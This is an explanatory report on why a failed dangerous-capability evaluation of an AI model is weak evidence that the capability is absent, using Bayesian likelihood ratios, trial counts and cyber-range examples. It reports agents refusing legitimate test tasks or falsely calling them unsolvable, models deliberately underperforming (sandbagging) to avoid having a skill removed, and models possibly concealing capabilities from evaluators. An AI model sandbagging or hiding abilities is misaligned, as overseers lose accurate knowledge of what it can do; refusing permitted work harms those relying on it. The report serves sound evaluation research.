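# Why failing to elicit a dangerous AI capability is weak evidence that the capability is absent

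## What a negative capability result is

A negative capability result is the outcome of a test in which an artificial intelligence (AI) model did not show a particular ability. This report covers tests for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a pathogen. AI companies and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), run these tests before a model is released. Testers often report a negative result in a sentence like "the model did not complete the task". How much readers can learn about the model from that result depends on how the testers built the test, how often they ran it and how hard they tried to make the model succeed.

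Most capability tests have the same parts. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the capability to be measured, the task, the exact system tested, and the rule for scoring its output. Its description of the system includes the conditions the system runs under: its settings, its tools, and any limit on how much text it may process. A dangerous-capability test also needs an account of who might do what harm with the model's help.

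### An invented test, from set-up to report

Suppose a developer worries that a criminal with little training could use its new model to steal customer records from a small firm. The developer cannot lawfully test this on a real firm, so its testers build a stand-in, an isolated network of six virtual machines. One machine holds a customer database, where the testers hide a random string of forty characters. The model starts with an ordinary employee's login and must find the string and submit it. Security specialists call this format "capture the flag", where the flag is the string.

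A language model by itself only produces text and cannot log in to anything, so the testers put it in a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on the network and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. The tools are a command line, the programming language Python and a few standard scanning programs. An attempt is one run at the task from a fresh start. It ends when the model submits the right string or uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write. The testers set this budget at 2.5 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and give no credit for partial progress.

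Evaluators run a model ten times on the task of breaking into a small company network, and all ten attempts fail. In several of them the model maps the network, finds an outdated file server, tries a known method of breaking into it and gets no further. The evaluators record "0 of 10" in the log and write in the technical part of the report that the model did not succeed in ten attempts. In the summary at the front, this becomes "the model could not compromise a small company network".

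Apart from the network, most of this is realistic. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a real test with the same structure. It used 40 capture-the-flag tasks from a public collection called Cybench, with ten runs at each, for a total of 400 attempts. Each run allowed up to 2.5 million tokens and used a similar loop with similar tools, and the score depended only on whether the model submitted the correct flag. A campaign is a whole testing effort of this kind, by one team with one method.

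### What "could not" may mean

People use "could not" for at least three different claims. The narrowest is that the model failed in these ten attempts, which is all the log directly establishes.

A wider claim is that the model has a low success rate under these conditions, where the success rate is the chance that a single attempt with the same scaffold, prompt, tools and budget would succeed. Ten failures are evidence of a low rate, but they are compatible with rates that would alarm a security officer. A model that succeeded once in every twenty attempts on average would still fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time.

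The widest claim is that the model would fail under any feasible elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting the model to plan or split up a task, giving it outside tools, generating many answers and keeping the best, improving the scaffold, and having groups of model instances criticise one another. Further training on the task is another technique. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The invented campaign tried one prompt and one scaffold, so its log gives almost no evidence of what other methods would have achieved.

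Yet a safety decision usually needs the widest claim, that no feasible elicitation would produce the capability. After release, users choose the prompts and the tools, and a thief who wants the customer records has no reason to stop after ten tries with the testers' scaffold. What is feasible depends on the thief, since, as AISI points out, malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the field and their access to computing power. A developer that offered a model only inside its own product, with fixed tools and a hard cap on use, might need only a claim about the success rate under those conditions. But developers don't release most general-purpose models this way, and that narrower claim would be of little use if someone stole the model itself and could train it further.

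### Why developers rely on negative results

The distinction matters in practice because developers act on negative results. Some tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, so a finding that a model is below a threshold can justify releasing it, or protecting it less than the next level would require. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, observe that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, often rely on the assumption that a model is unlikely to cause harm with a capability it does not show in tests.

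Recent releases follow the pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not those relevant to making novel ones. This is partly because Opus 5.5 still had several weaknesses that Anthropic judged had kept an earlier model below the higher threshold. Identifying specific weaknesses gives better evidence than a score of zero alone, but the conclusion is still inferred from what the model did in tests. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards it had given two earlier models. OpenAI made a similar distinction in November, when it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and that its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If a model falls short because of the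 test rather than a lack of capability, the developer has chosen safeguards for a weaker model than the one it is releasing.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

If the model in the invented test had submitted the right string even once, it could not plausibly have guessed it, because the string is forty random characters long. The testers would still have to rule out a shortcut, such as a copy of the string in a folder that any employee can open. Dubois and colleagues include flags hidden in unintended places among the faults to look for. After that check, a single success would prove that the model can do the task under those conditions, however many other attempts failed. It would not prove that the model could rob a real firm, whose defenders might notice the intrusion and whose network might be harder to enter.

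A failure has no such direct reading. At least six explanations fit the ten zeros:

- The model really lacks the ability.
- It succeeds now and then, and the testers had bad luck.
- It was on a workable path when the token budget ran out.
- The elicitation was poor, and a better prompt or scaffold would have carried it through.
- The test was broken; perhaps the database machine had crashed and nobody could have reached the flag.
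- The model refused the task or held back.

Several of these can be true at once, and the score looks the same in every case. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* notes that its pass rates show how often agents failed but not why. The institute reviewed 6,390 attempts at 71 capture-the-flag tasks by agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered the model provider's filter for policy violations in 30% of its attempts. Several gave up easily on difficult tasks, and roughly 30% of their messages said something like "the task can't be solved with the information provided".

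Dubois and colleagues found refusals in much the same way. Scores on a cyber test were lower than they expected, so they read some transcripts and found agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. A faulty test environment can be just as hard to spot from the score. Transluce, which makes software for analysing agent transcripts, found that the cyber benchmark InterCode lacked software packages that the agent was trying to use. Adding them raised the solve rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 68.6% to 78%.

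So far, researchers have seen models deliberately underperform, or sandbag, mainly in staged experiments. The textbook chapter *Limitations* describes one in which several models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse at arithmetic on purpose when they had reason to think that a high score would lead developers to remove the skill. Because the experimenters gave the models that information, the result shows that models can sandbag, but not how often they do it unprompted.

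Unlike refusals and crashed machines, poor elicitation may not be visible in the transcripts, because they don't show what the model would have done with a better scaffold. The usual way to find out is to build one. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error) in a test suite called CyberSecEval 2. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model a new scaffold, and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% over several.

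One British test produced both a success and a negative result. AISI built Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated company network on which testers let models practise attacks), with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. So both newer models can break into a network like this one without human help. However, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards engaged.

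GPT-5.6 Sol's failure has fewer possible explanations than usual, because the range was plainly solvable and a refusal is less likely with safeguards off. Real inability may well be the best guess, but too small a budget or poor elicitation could also explain the failure. The successful runs give some idea of how much the budget can matter. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to get in. If AISI had stopped every run at 15 hours, it would have recorded at least half of that model's twelve successes as failures, even though the model would have been no different.

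### Lower bounds, and what tests cannot yet rule out

Because of this asymmetry, researchers describe test results as lower bounds, meaning that a model can reach at least the level testers have seen and may be capable of more. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that tests can establish lower bounds on capability but cannot establish upper bounds. This is because there are "no principled methods to tell whether capabilities are being optimally elicited", and more training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model might turn failure into success. They conclude that failing to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it.

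Barnett and Thiergart accept that failing to elicit a capability could be meaningful evidence about the risk of human misuse. Testers would not have to rule out every possible way of eliciting it, only the ways attackers could find. Testers can also have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to versions of the model without safety training or the freedom to train it for the dangerous task. If testers reliably did better than attackers, their failures would be evidence that attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current tests don't meet this standard. They also think this reasoning fails for an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes, since the system might use abilities that no human tester had managed to elicit.

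*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a related limit: a model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like a model that lacks the capability. A safety case based only on behaviour must therefore assume that the model is cooperating. The theorem does not estimate how likely any actual model is to conceal a capability. Even if a model is trying its best, an evaluation can miss a capability because of bad luck, a limited budget, poor elicitation or a faulty test.

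Caution about negative results extends well beyond critics of the AI companies. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities, says that the tests available so far generally cannot rule out that a model has a particular harmful ability. Dawn Song, Lan Xue, Yoshua Bengio and five others drafted it, then revised it with comments from participants at an April 2025 conference. Its contributors, who took part as individuals, include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several government institutes. A failed attempt to elicit a capability can still make the capability less likely, even if it doesn't rule it out. How much less likely depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a failure if the model has the capability, divided by its probability if the model lacks it.

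## How much one failed campaign should change belief

If a success would make it more likely that the model has the capability, a failure must make it less likely, even if only slightly. The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false as a general rule, though someone could apply it to the ten failed attempts on the invented company network. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives two well-known uses of the saying. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, applied it to the failure of United Nations inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the astronomer Carl Sagan applied it to the lack of any sign of intelligent life on other planets.

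### Searches that could have found something

The saying guards against the argument from ignorance, which is concluding that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true. Stephens agrees with the philosopher Douglas Walton that some of these arguments are good, but they need a second premise, that we would have evidence for the claim if it were true. Someone who sees no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin can reasonably conclude that no bear has visited lately, because a bear would have left tracks. In a capability test, the second premise is "if the model could do this, our campaign would have shown it". Evaluators can rarely assert that outright, but they can assign a detection probability, q, which is the chance that a campaign would show the capability if the model has it.

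Stephens shows that a failed search counts against a hypothesis when the searcher is not already certain of it, the evidence sought is more likely to turn up if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the searcher takes all relevant background knowledge into account. If a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, clean snow is equally likely whether or not a bear visited, so it is not evidence either way. A person who never looks outside also learns nothing from seeing no tracks. If the database machine in the invented test had crashed before the first attempt, every model would have scored zero, and the evaluators would learn nothing about this model from the ten failures. The saying holds for searches like these, which could not have found anything.

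The proof for all other searches takes two lines. Write C for "the model has the capability". Before the campaign a reader gives C some probability, called the prior. Afterwards the reader holds a revised probability, the posterior, which depends on the result. The laws of probability tie them together:

P(C) = P(C | success) × P(success) + P(C | failure) × P(failure)

Here P(C | success) is the probability of C given that the campaign succeeded. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two possible posteriors, so the prior lies between them. If success would raise the probability of C, then failure must lower it.

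The same equation yields a more general rule, that the expected posterior equals the prior. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a process that has produced five successes in a row. An analyst is weighing two hypotheses, that the success rate is exactly one half and that it could be anything, and now gives the second a probability of 84%. A sixth success, which has a probability of about 80%, would raise this to 90%, while a failure would cut it to 60%. Weighted by their probabilities, the small rise and the large fall cancel exactly, so the analyst cannot expect in advance to end up more convinced. In capability campaigns, failure is often the result the evaluators expected, so it should change their belief only a little.

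### The two likelihood ratios

Getting from the direction of the change to its size takes Bayes's theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 and a probability of 75% is odds of 3. The theorem then reads:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

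Two numbers fix the likelihood ratio of a campaign. One is q. The other is the false-positive rate, f, which is the chance that the campaign would seem to show the capability in a model that lacks it. A model with the capability fails the campaign with probability 1 − q, and a model without it fails with probability 1 − f. This gives:

likelihood ratio of a failure = (1 − q) / (1 − f)

likelihood ratio of a success = q / f

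Suppose the evaluators in the invented network test start with a 50% probability that the model has the capability. They think that if some feasible elicitation would get the model into the network, their own campaign had a 30% chance of managing it (q = 0.3). They also think there is a 1% chance that a shortcut would pass their checks as a real break-in (f = 0.01). The failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.99, or about 0.71, and lowers the probability of the capability from 50% to about 41%. A success would have had a ratio of 0.3/0.01, or 30, and would have raised the probability to about 97%.

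The rule about expected posteriors holds here too. Before the campaign, the evaluators should have given success a probability of 15.5% and failure 84.5%. Success would have raised their estimate of the probability that the capability is present by about 47 percentage points, and failure lowers it by about 9. These changes cancel when weighted by the probabilities of success and failure.

The false-positive rate f mainly affects how much a success should change belief. If the evaluators checked less carefully for shortcuts and f rose to 0.1, a success would raise the probability only to 75% instead of 97%, while a failure would leave it at 44% instead of 41%. Evaluators therefore need a low f for their successes to be convincing, and a high q for their failures to be.

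These calculations use only the final score, but the log usually contains more evidence. In several of the ten attempts, the model mapped the network and found an outdated file server. Suppose half of the capable models that fail this campaign would get that far, but only a tenth of the incapable ones. The probability of both failure and this partial progress is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for a capable model and 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 for an incapable one. The likelihood ratio is about 3.5, so the evaluators should raise their probability that the model is capable from 50% to 78%, even though the score alone would lower it. This is Stephens's condition about using all the evidence, and it is a good reason to distrust a summary that gives only the score.

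### Failure as a sign of hiding

A suspicious reader may object that failure is what one would expect from a model that was hiding its abilities. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) addresses arguments of this form. Anyone who treats the absence of sabotage as evidence of a secret network of saboteurs must accept that actual sabotage would be evidence against one. Likewise, anyone who thinks that failing to elicit a capability makes its presence more likely must accept that eliciting it would make its presence less likely, which is absurd.

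The objection is partly right, because a failed campaign can make it slightly more likely that the model is hiding the capability, even though it makes the capability less likely overall. Suppose a reader starts with 50% on the model lacking the capability, 45% on its having the capability and trying its best, and 5% on its having the capability and holding back. A model that holds back always fails, and a capable model that tries succeeds in a third of campaigns, so q = 0.3 across the two capable cases. With f set to zero, a failure raises the probability of inability to about 59%, lowers that of a capable model that tried to about 35%, and raises that of a capable model that held back to about 6%.

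### How the detection probability sets the strength of a failure

When evaluators verify every apparent success, f is close to zero and the likelihood ratio of a failure is about 1 − q. The table shows the probability that the capability is present after one failed campaign, for three priors.

| Detection probability (q) | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
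| 0.05 | 9.5% | 49% | 89.5% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 41% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

Let q be the probability that a campaign would elicit a capability if the model had it. For a reader who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the capability is present, a failed campaign with q = 0.9 lowers that estimate to 9%, which could reasonably change a decision about safeguards. A failed campaign with q = 0.05 lowers it only to 49%, which is practically no change. A published report could describe both campaigns in the same words.

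The value of q also depends on what the evaluators mean by the capability. If the ten attempts were independent, a model that succeeds half the time under these exact conditions would fail all ten about once in a thousand times, so q is 0.999 and the failure is close to decisive evidence against that level of capability. For a model that succeeds 5% of the time, q is only 0.4. If the capability means that any feasible elicitation would work, q depends mostly on how good the evaluators' one prompt and one scaffold were, and the 0.999 does not apply.

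Evaluators seldom publish q, though they could estimate it by running the same campaign on a model known to have the capability (discussed in a later section). Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none report how often their procedure succeeds on them. Kaur concludes that without this rate a negative result "cannot be weighed at all". This slightly overstates the problem, because a reader can still calculate what q a conclusion requires and judge whether the campaign could plausibly reach it. For a single failed campaign to lower a 50% prior to 5%, q must be about 0.95. It is clearly implausible that the invented test, with one scaffold and ten attempts, would find the capability nineteen times out of twenty.

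### When nobody knows q

Evaluators usually have only a rough idea of q, but for a single campaign only its mean matters. The probability that a capable model fails is the average of 1 − q over the possible values of q, weighted by their probabilities, which equals one minus the mean of q.

Let q be the probability that a campaign elicits the capability if the model has it, and f the probability that it appears to elicit the capability if the model lacks it. Suppose the evaluators think there is a 50% chance that their scaffold suits the task, and that q is 0.9 if it does and 0.05 if it doesn't. The mean of q is then 0.475. If f is zero, a failed campaign lowers a 50% prior that the model has the capability to about 34%.

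A failed campaign should also make the evaluators less confident in their scaffold, because a bad scaffold makes failure more likely. They should raise their probability that the scaffold is bad from 50% to 64%. The posterior probability that the capability is present is 9% with a good scaffold and 49% with a bad one, and weighting these by the updated scaffold probabilities gives 34%. Taking the midpoint instead gives 29%, which overstates the evidence that the capability is absent.

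The average has to be taken over cases in which the model has the capability. A model able to break into networks may also be better than a weak one at noticing that it is being tested. If so, evaluators who estimate q from how openly weaker models behave will overestimate it. The mean is also not enough when there are several campaigns, because the same flaw may spoil all of them.

### Discrimination matters more than success rate

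So far f has been small. When f is large, a failure may be weak evidence that the capability is absent, even if the procedure nearly always draws a success from capable models. Kaur makes this point about red teaming, in which testers attack a model to try to get harmful output. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the results differ between models that have the capability and models that lack it, so a high rate of successful attacks does not by itself show that the test is strong.

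In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so its failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. If it succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead, the ratio would be two thirds. Starting from a 50% probability that the model is unsafe, failure would lower that probability to 10% in the first case and 40% in the second. If both success rates were 90%, failure would provide no information. Kaur measures this information in bits, as the size of the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. One bit halves or doubles the odds, and failure in the first case provides 3.17 bits.

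A capability test can have a high f if, for instance, its graders accept any laboratory protocol that looks plausible. A model with no real skill in biology would then pass most of the time.

A failure can still be strong evidence when f is high. Consider testing whether a model could break into a company network by asking it to write a short working program. Many models that could never break in would pass, so f might be 0.85. But nearly every model that could break in would pass too. If q is 0.999, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.001/0.15, which lowers a 50% prior that the model can break in to below 1%. Failing at something that the dangerous task requires can therefore be much stronger evidence than failing at the dangerous task itself. The evaluators would still have to make sure that the model had not refused and that the software worked, because a 5% chance of a refusal or a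 software fault would cap q at about 0.95.

How much a negative result should change belief can depend on the number of trials, n. Kaur compares a model that can produce a harmful output under some elicitation with one that cannot, and writes that a negative result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 "whatever n is", because rare events usually fail to appear in either case. Kaur's own figures show that this is not true in general. A model that produces the output once in a thousand trials on average has a 59.4% chance of producing none in 520 trials, but only a 0.7% chance of producing none in 5,000. So q, the chance of seeing the output at least once, rises from about 0.4 to more than 0.99, and a failure lowers a 50% prior to 37% after 520 trials but to below 1% after 5,000. Kaur's remark is fair at a rate of one in 100,000, where the chance of seeing nothing in 5,000 trials is still 95.1%.

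A failed campaign is almost no evidence that a capability is absent when q, the probability that the campaign would elicit the capability if the model had it, is near zero. More trials help only if they raise q. For example, if the model always misunderstands a prompt, repeating that prompt a million times leaves q at zero.

### Where the prior comes from

All these calculations start from a prior, which the campaign does not supply. In the Bayesian approach, a prior is a degree of belief, or credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the idea that beliefs vary in strength as central to the approach. A prior can still have better or worse grounds.

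The best basis for a prior about a new AI model is usually its predecessors' records and its own results on similar tasks. For someone who knew that GPT-6 Astra had solved AISI's Zero Energy range every time, a sensible prior for GPT-6.2 Astra would have been much higher than 50%. A single failed campaign would then have been more likely to mean a fault in the test than a missing capability. If a model cannot write working code at all, a prior of well under 1% that it can break into a defended network is easy to justify. When models improve quickly, predecessors are a poorer guide, and a prior based on what failed a year ago is likely to be too low.

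Facts used to set the prior must not also enter the likelihood ratio, because they would then count twice. If a reader sets the prior after seeing that the model found the outdated file server, the likelihood ratio must exclude that discovery.

One failed campaign does little to bring reasonable readers into agreement. Suppose one reader starts with a 10% belief that the capability is present and another with 90%, and both accept a 0.3 chance, q, that the campaign would have elicited it if it were. They end at 7% and 86%. Both multiplied their odds by the same number, so the second reader's odds remain 81 times the first's. A campaign with a q of 0.99 would bring even the more worried reader down to 8%. Readers of the same log can also reasonably disagree about q. One who starts at 10% and trusts the scaffold enough to set q at 0.9 ends at about 1%, while another who starts at 90% and sets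 q at 0.05 ends at 89.5%.

### Leaving the prior out

One response is to stop arguing about priors and report only the likelihood ratio. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) treats failed searches this way in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, using the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities gives the strength of the support. In Sober's main example, biologists try to learn whether two species share an ancestor by looking for fossils of a form intermediate between them. Finding such a fossil is more probable if the species share an ancestor than if they don't. Finding none is therefore less probable if they share an ancestor than if they don't, so a failed search counts against common ancestry.

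Sober therefore thinks the saying is literally false. In his view, people who use it should mean that absence of evidence is often very *weak* evidence of absence. This fits the table above, since an expedition that digs in a few places has a low chance of finding any particular fossil, and its failure barely changes the odds.

In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a comment on Sober's paper, Strevens (2008) accepts the mathematics but doubts that the likelihood ratio is as neutral as it looks. A simpler question is whether the intermediate form ever existed. If it didn't, the expedition will certainly find no fossil of it. If it did, the chance of finding nothing depends on where the animals lived, how they died, whether any of them fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Investigators will give different probabilities to each of these and so arrive at different likelihood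 ratios, which brings back the subjectivity that Sober hoped to avoid by leaving out the prior.

By contrast, everyone must agree that finding the fossil settles the matter, however much they disagree about the exact chance of finding it, because that chance is zero if the form never existed and greater than zero if it did. Strevens therefore proposes reading the saying as "absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence". Capability tests are closely parallel when f is zero, since one verified success is decisive whatever q is, while the meaning of a failure depends entirely on q. The parallel is weaker when f is above zero, because a success then has a likelihood ratio of q/f, and readers who disagree about q will also disagree about how much a success shows.

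The contrast also holds when the question is whether the species share an ancestor. To put invented numbers on Strevens's argument, suppose the intermediate form certainly existed if they do and had a 10% chance of existing if they don't. Let d be the chance that the expedition finds a fossil of the form if it existed. The likelihood ratio for a find is d/(0.1 × d), which is 10 whatever the value of d. The ratio for a failure is (1 − d)/(1 − 0.1 × d), which depends on d. It is 0.53 when d is 0.5 and 0.99 when d is 0.01.

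Everyone can agree that a failed search counts against the hypothesis to some degree, but Strevens calls that agreement "worthless" unless people also agree on how much. No amount of fruitless searching would then be scientific evidence that something doesn't exist, unless the searchers had looked everywhere. Strevens presents this as an interpretation of what statisticians mean by the saying, and concedes that the doctrine may go too far.

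*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the same difficulty in assessing an argument that a model is safe because it lacks the abilities needed for scheming (covertly working against its developers). The reviewers considered likelihood ratios but left point estimates out of their main text, partly because the probabilities required were "highly subjective" and partly because the pieces of evidence overlapped. They used grades instead, and rated the stealth tests as only "weak confirmation" that the model lacks the stealth of a top human expert in ways that would matter after deployment, but as moderate support for a more limited claim. They asked separately whether the tests represent the ability, whether the model really did badly on them, and whether that result carries over to deployment. A low score can firmly answer the second question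 and leave the other two open, but q for the claim about deployment depends on all three.

Grades are an honest choice when nobody can defend a single number. But disagreement about q matters less than Strevens suggests, because a decision seldom needs an exact value. Suppose the evaluators of the invented network test can agree only that q is between 0.1 and 0.5. With a prior of 50% and f at zero, the failure lowers the probability that the model can break into the network to 47% if q is 0.1, or 33% if q is 0.5. Anyone who shares that prior can accept that the model may well have the capability, whichever end of the range they prefer.

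## How many attempts a negative result needs

Evaluators can rarely calculate the full probability that a campaign will detect a capability, but they can calculate the part that depends on the number of attempts. If they assume a success rate, they can use simple arithmetic to find the chance of at least one success in a series of attempts. They can also use it to find the highest success rate that remains plausible after a series of failures.

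### What a series of failures rules out

Let p be the model's success rate under the conditions of the test. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chance of success in another, the probabilities multiply:

P(no success in n attempts) = (1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, a test of ten attempts would miss the capability about 90% of the time, since 0.99^10 is about 0.90. An attacker who made 500 attempts with the same model would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

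A short test can miss even quite common events. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) measures how often AI agents cause irreversible damage while they work. The most capable model tested caused such damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and ten runs would all miss it 18% of the time.

To run the arithmetic backwards, evaluators look for the success rate at which their series of failures would have had a probability of exactly 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper confidence bound, the highest success rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence:

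upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has suffered a side effect, and also use it to plan such trials. For example, doctors expect up to 31% of patients to lose hearing permanently after initial doses of the cancer drug cisplatin. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

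When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report operations on a series of more than 30 patients without complications.

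| Failures in a row | Exact 95% upper bound on p | Rule of three | Chance of this record if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 37% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.004% |

The ten failures in the invented network test are compatible with a model that breaks in on a quarter of its attempts. Halving the upper bound on the success rate takes about twice as many attempts, so evaluators need hundreds or thousands of attempts to rule out low success rates.

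The formula accounts only for the number of attempts. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking two questions about any report that "no serious adverse effects were seen": how many patients the researchers studied and for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. Similarly, a hundred failures put p below 3% only for the scaffold the testers used.

### What 95% confidence means

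A 95% upper bound means that if the true success rate were above the bound, evaluators would see no successes less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what they believed about the rate before testing. Evaluators who rely on such bounds will occasionally be wrong.

*What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) reports a simulated workflow setting in which the chance of success was known to be exactly 1 in 70, or 1.43%, yet all 256 independent runs failed. That had only a 2.5% chance of happening. The formula above gives an upper bound of 1.16% for 256 failures, so it would have ruled out the true rate. The paper used a slightly wider interval, which reached 1.48%, and did not treat the zero as proof of impossibility. It also tried bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples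 from the results already collected, but this could not help because every sample drawn from a set of failures contains only failures.

To assign probabilities to values of p, an analyst needs a prior, and the choice matters when there are no successes. If the analyst starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the average estimate of p after ten failures is 8.3%. Under the Jeffreys prior, another common default, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, it is 4.5%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should instead choose a prior that reflects what they know. They also warn that an upper bound chosen out of caution may backfire in later calculations. For example, an evaluator who took 26% as a cautious estimate of p would expect a 95% chance of at least one success in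 ten further attempts, and might plan a follow-up test of only ten. If p were really 1%, that chance would be only 10%.

### Testing for absence against a threshold

A bound of 3% is reassuring only if a success rate of 3% would be acceptable. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, therefore treat a claim of absence as a one-sided test against a threshold rate. Evaluators choose the threshold, assume that the model's success rate is at least that high, and conclude that it is lower only if their results would be improbable under that assumption. With a threshold of 1% and a 5% chance of error, 299 attempts without a success are enough.

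The number of failures evaluators need should depend on how many attempts an attacker could make. Suppose an attacker can make N attempts, and a developer wants to claim with 95% confidence that the attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once. If the evaluators rely only on counting failures, the formulas above imply that they need about 58N failures, or more than 29,000 for an attacker with 500 attempts. Even to claim with the same confidence that the attacker's chance is below 50%, they need more than 4N failures.

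Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive power curves for such tests, where power is the chance that evaluators can conclude that the success rate is below the threshold when it really is. The 299-attempt test always clears a model that never succeeds. But it clears a model with a success rate of 0.1% only 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% only 22% of the time, because a single success is enough to fail the model. If evaluators run 473 attempts instead, they can tolerate one success, and the model with a rate of 0.1% passes 92% of the time. A verified success still proves that the model can do the task, so the longer test can support a claim that success is rare, but not that it is impossible.

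Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative results are underpowered at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply. Even if a model fails all ten attempts in a small test, the result cannot rule out a true success rate below 26% at 95% confidence.

Evaluators can often stop sooner if they check the results after every attempt. In the sequential probability ratio test, they calculate how many times more likely the results are under a low success rate than under the threshold rate, and stop once this ratio is high or low enough to decide between the two. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate that, for a model without the capability, this cuts the average number of trials by as much as 40% without changing the error rates. For example, a test that compares a rate of 0.1% with a threshold of 1%, and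 has about the same error rates as the 473-attempt test, can stop after 322 failures in a row, which is 32% fewer attempts. Each failure multiplies the ratio by about 1.009. A success divides it by ten, and it takes about 254 more failures to make up for that.

Evaluators have to fix the stopping rule in advance. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that checking the same claim repeatedly against an ordinary cutoff makes it more likely that a result will cross the cutoff by chance. Suppose evaluators plan 299 attempts, see one success, and then extend the test to 473 so that they can apply the rule that allows one success. Either rule alone would wrongly clear a model with a success rate of exactly 1% about 5% of the time, but trying one and then the other would wrongly clear it 7.6% of the time.

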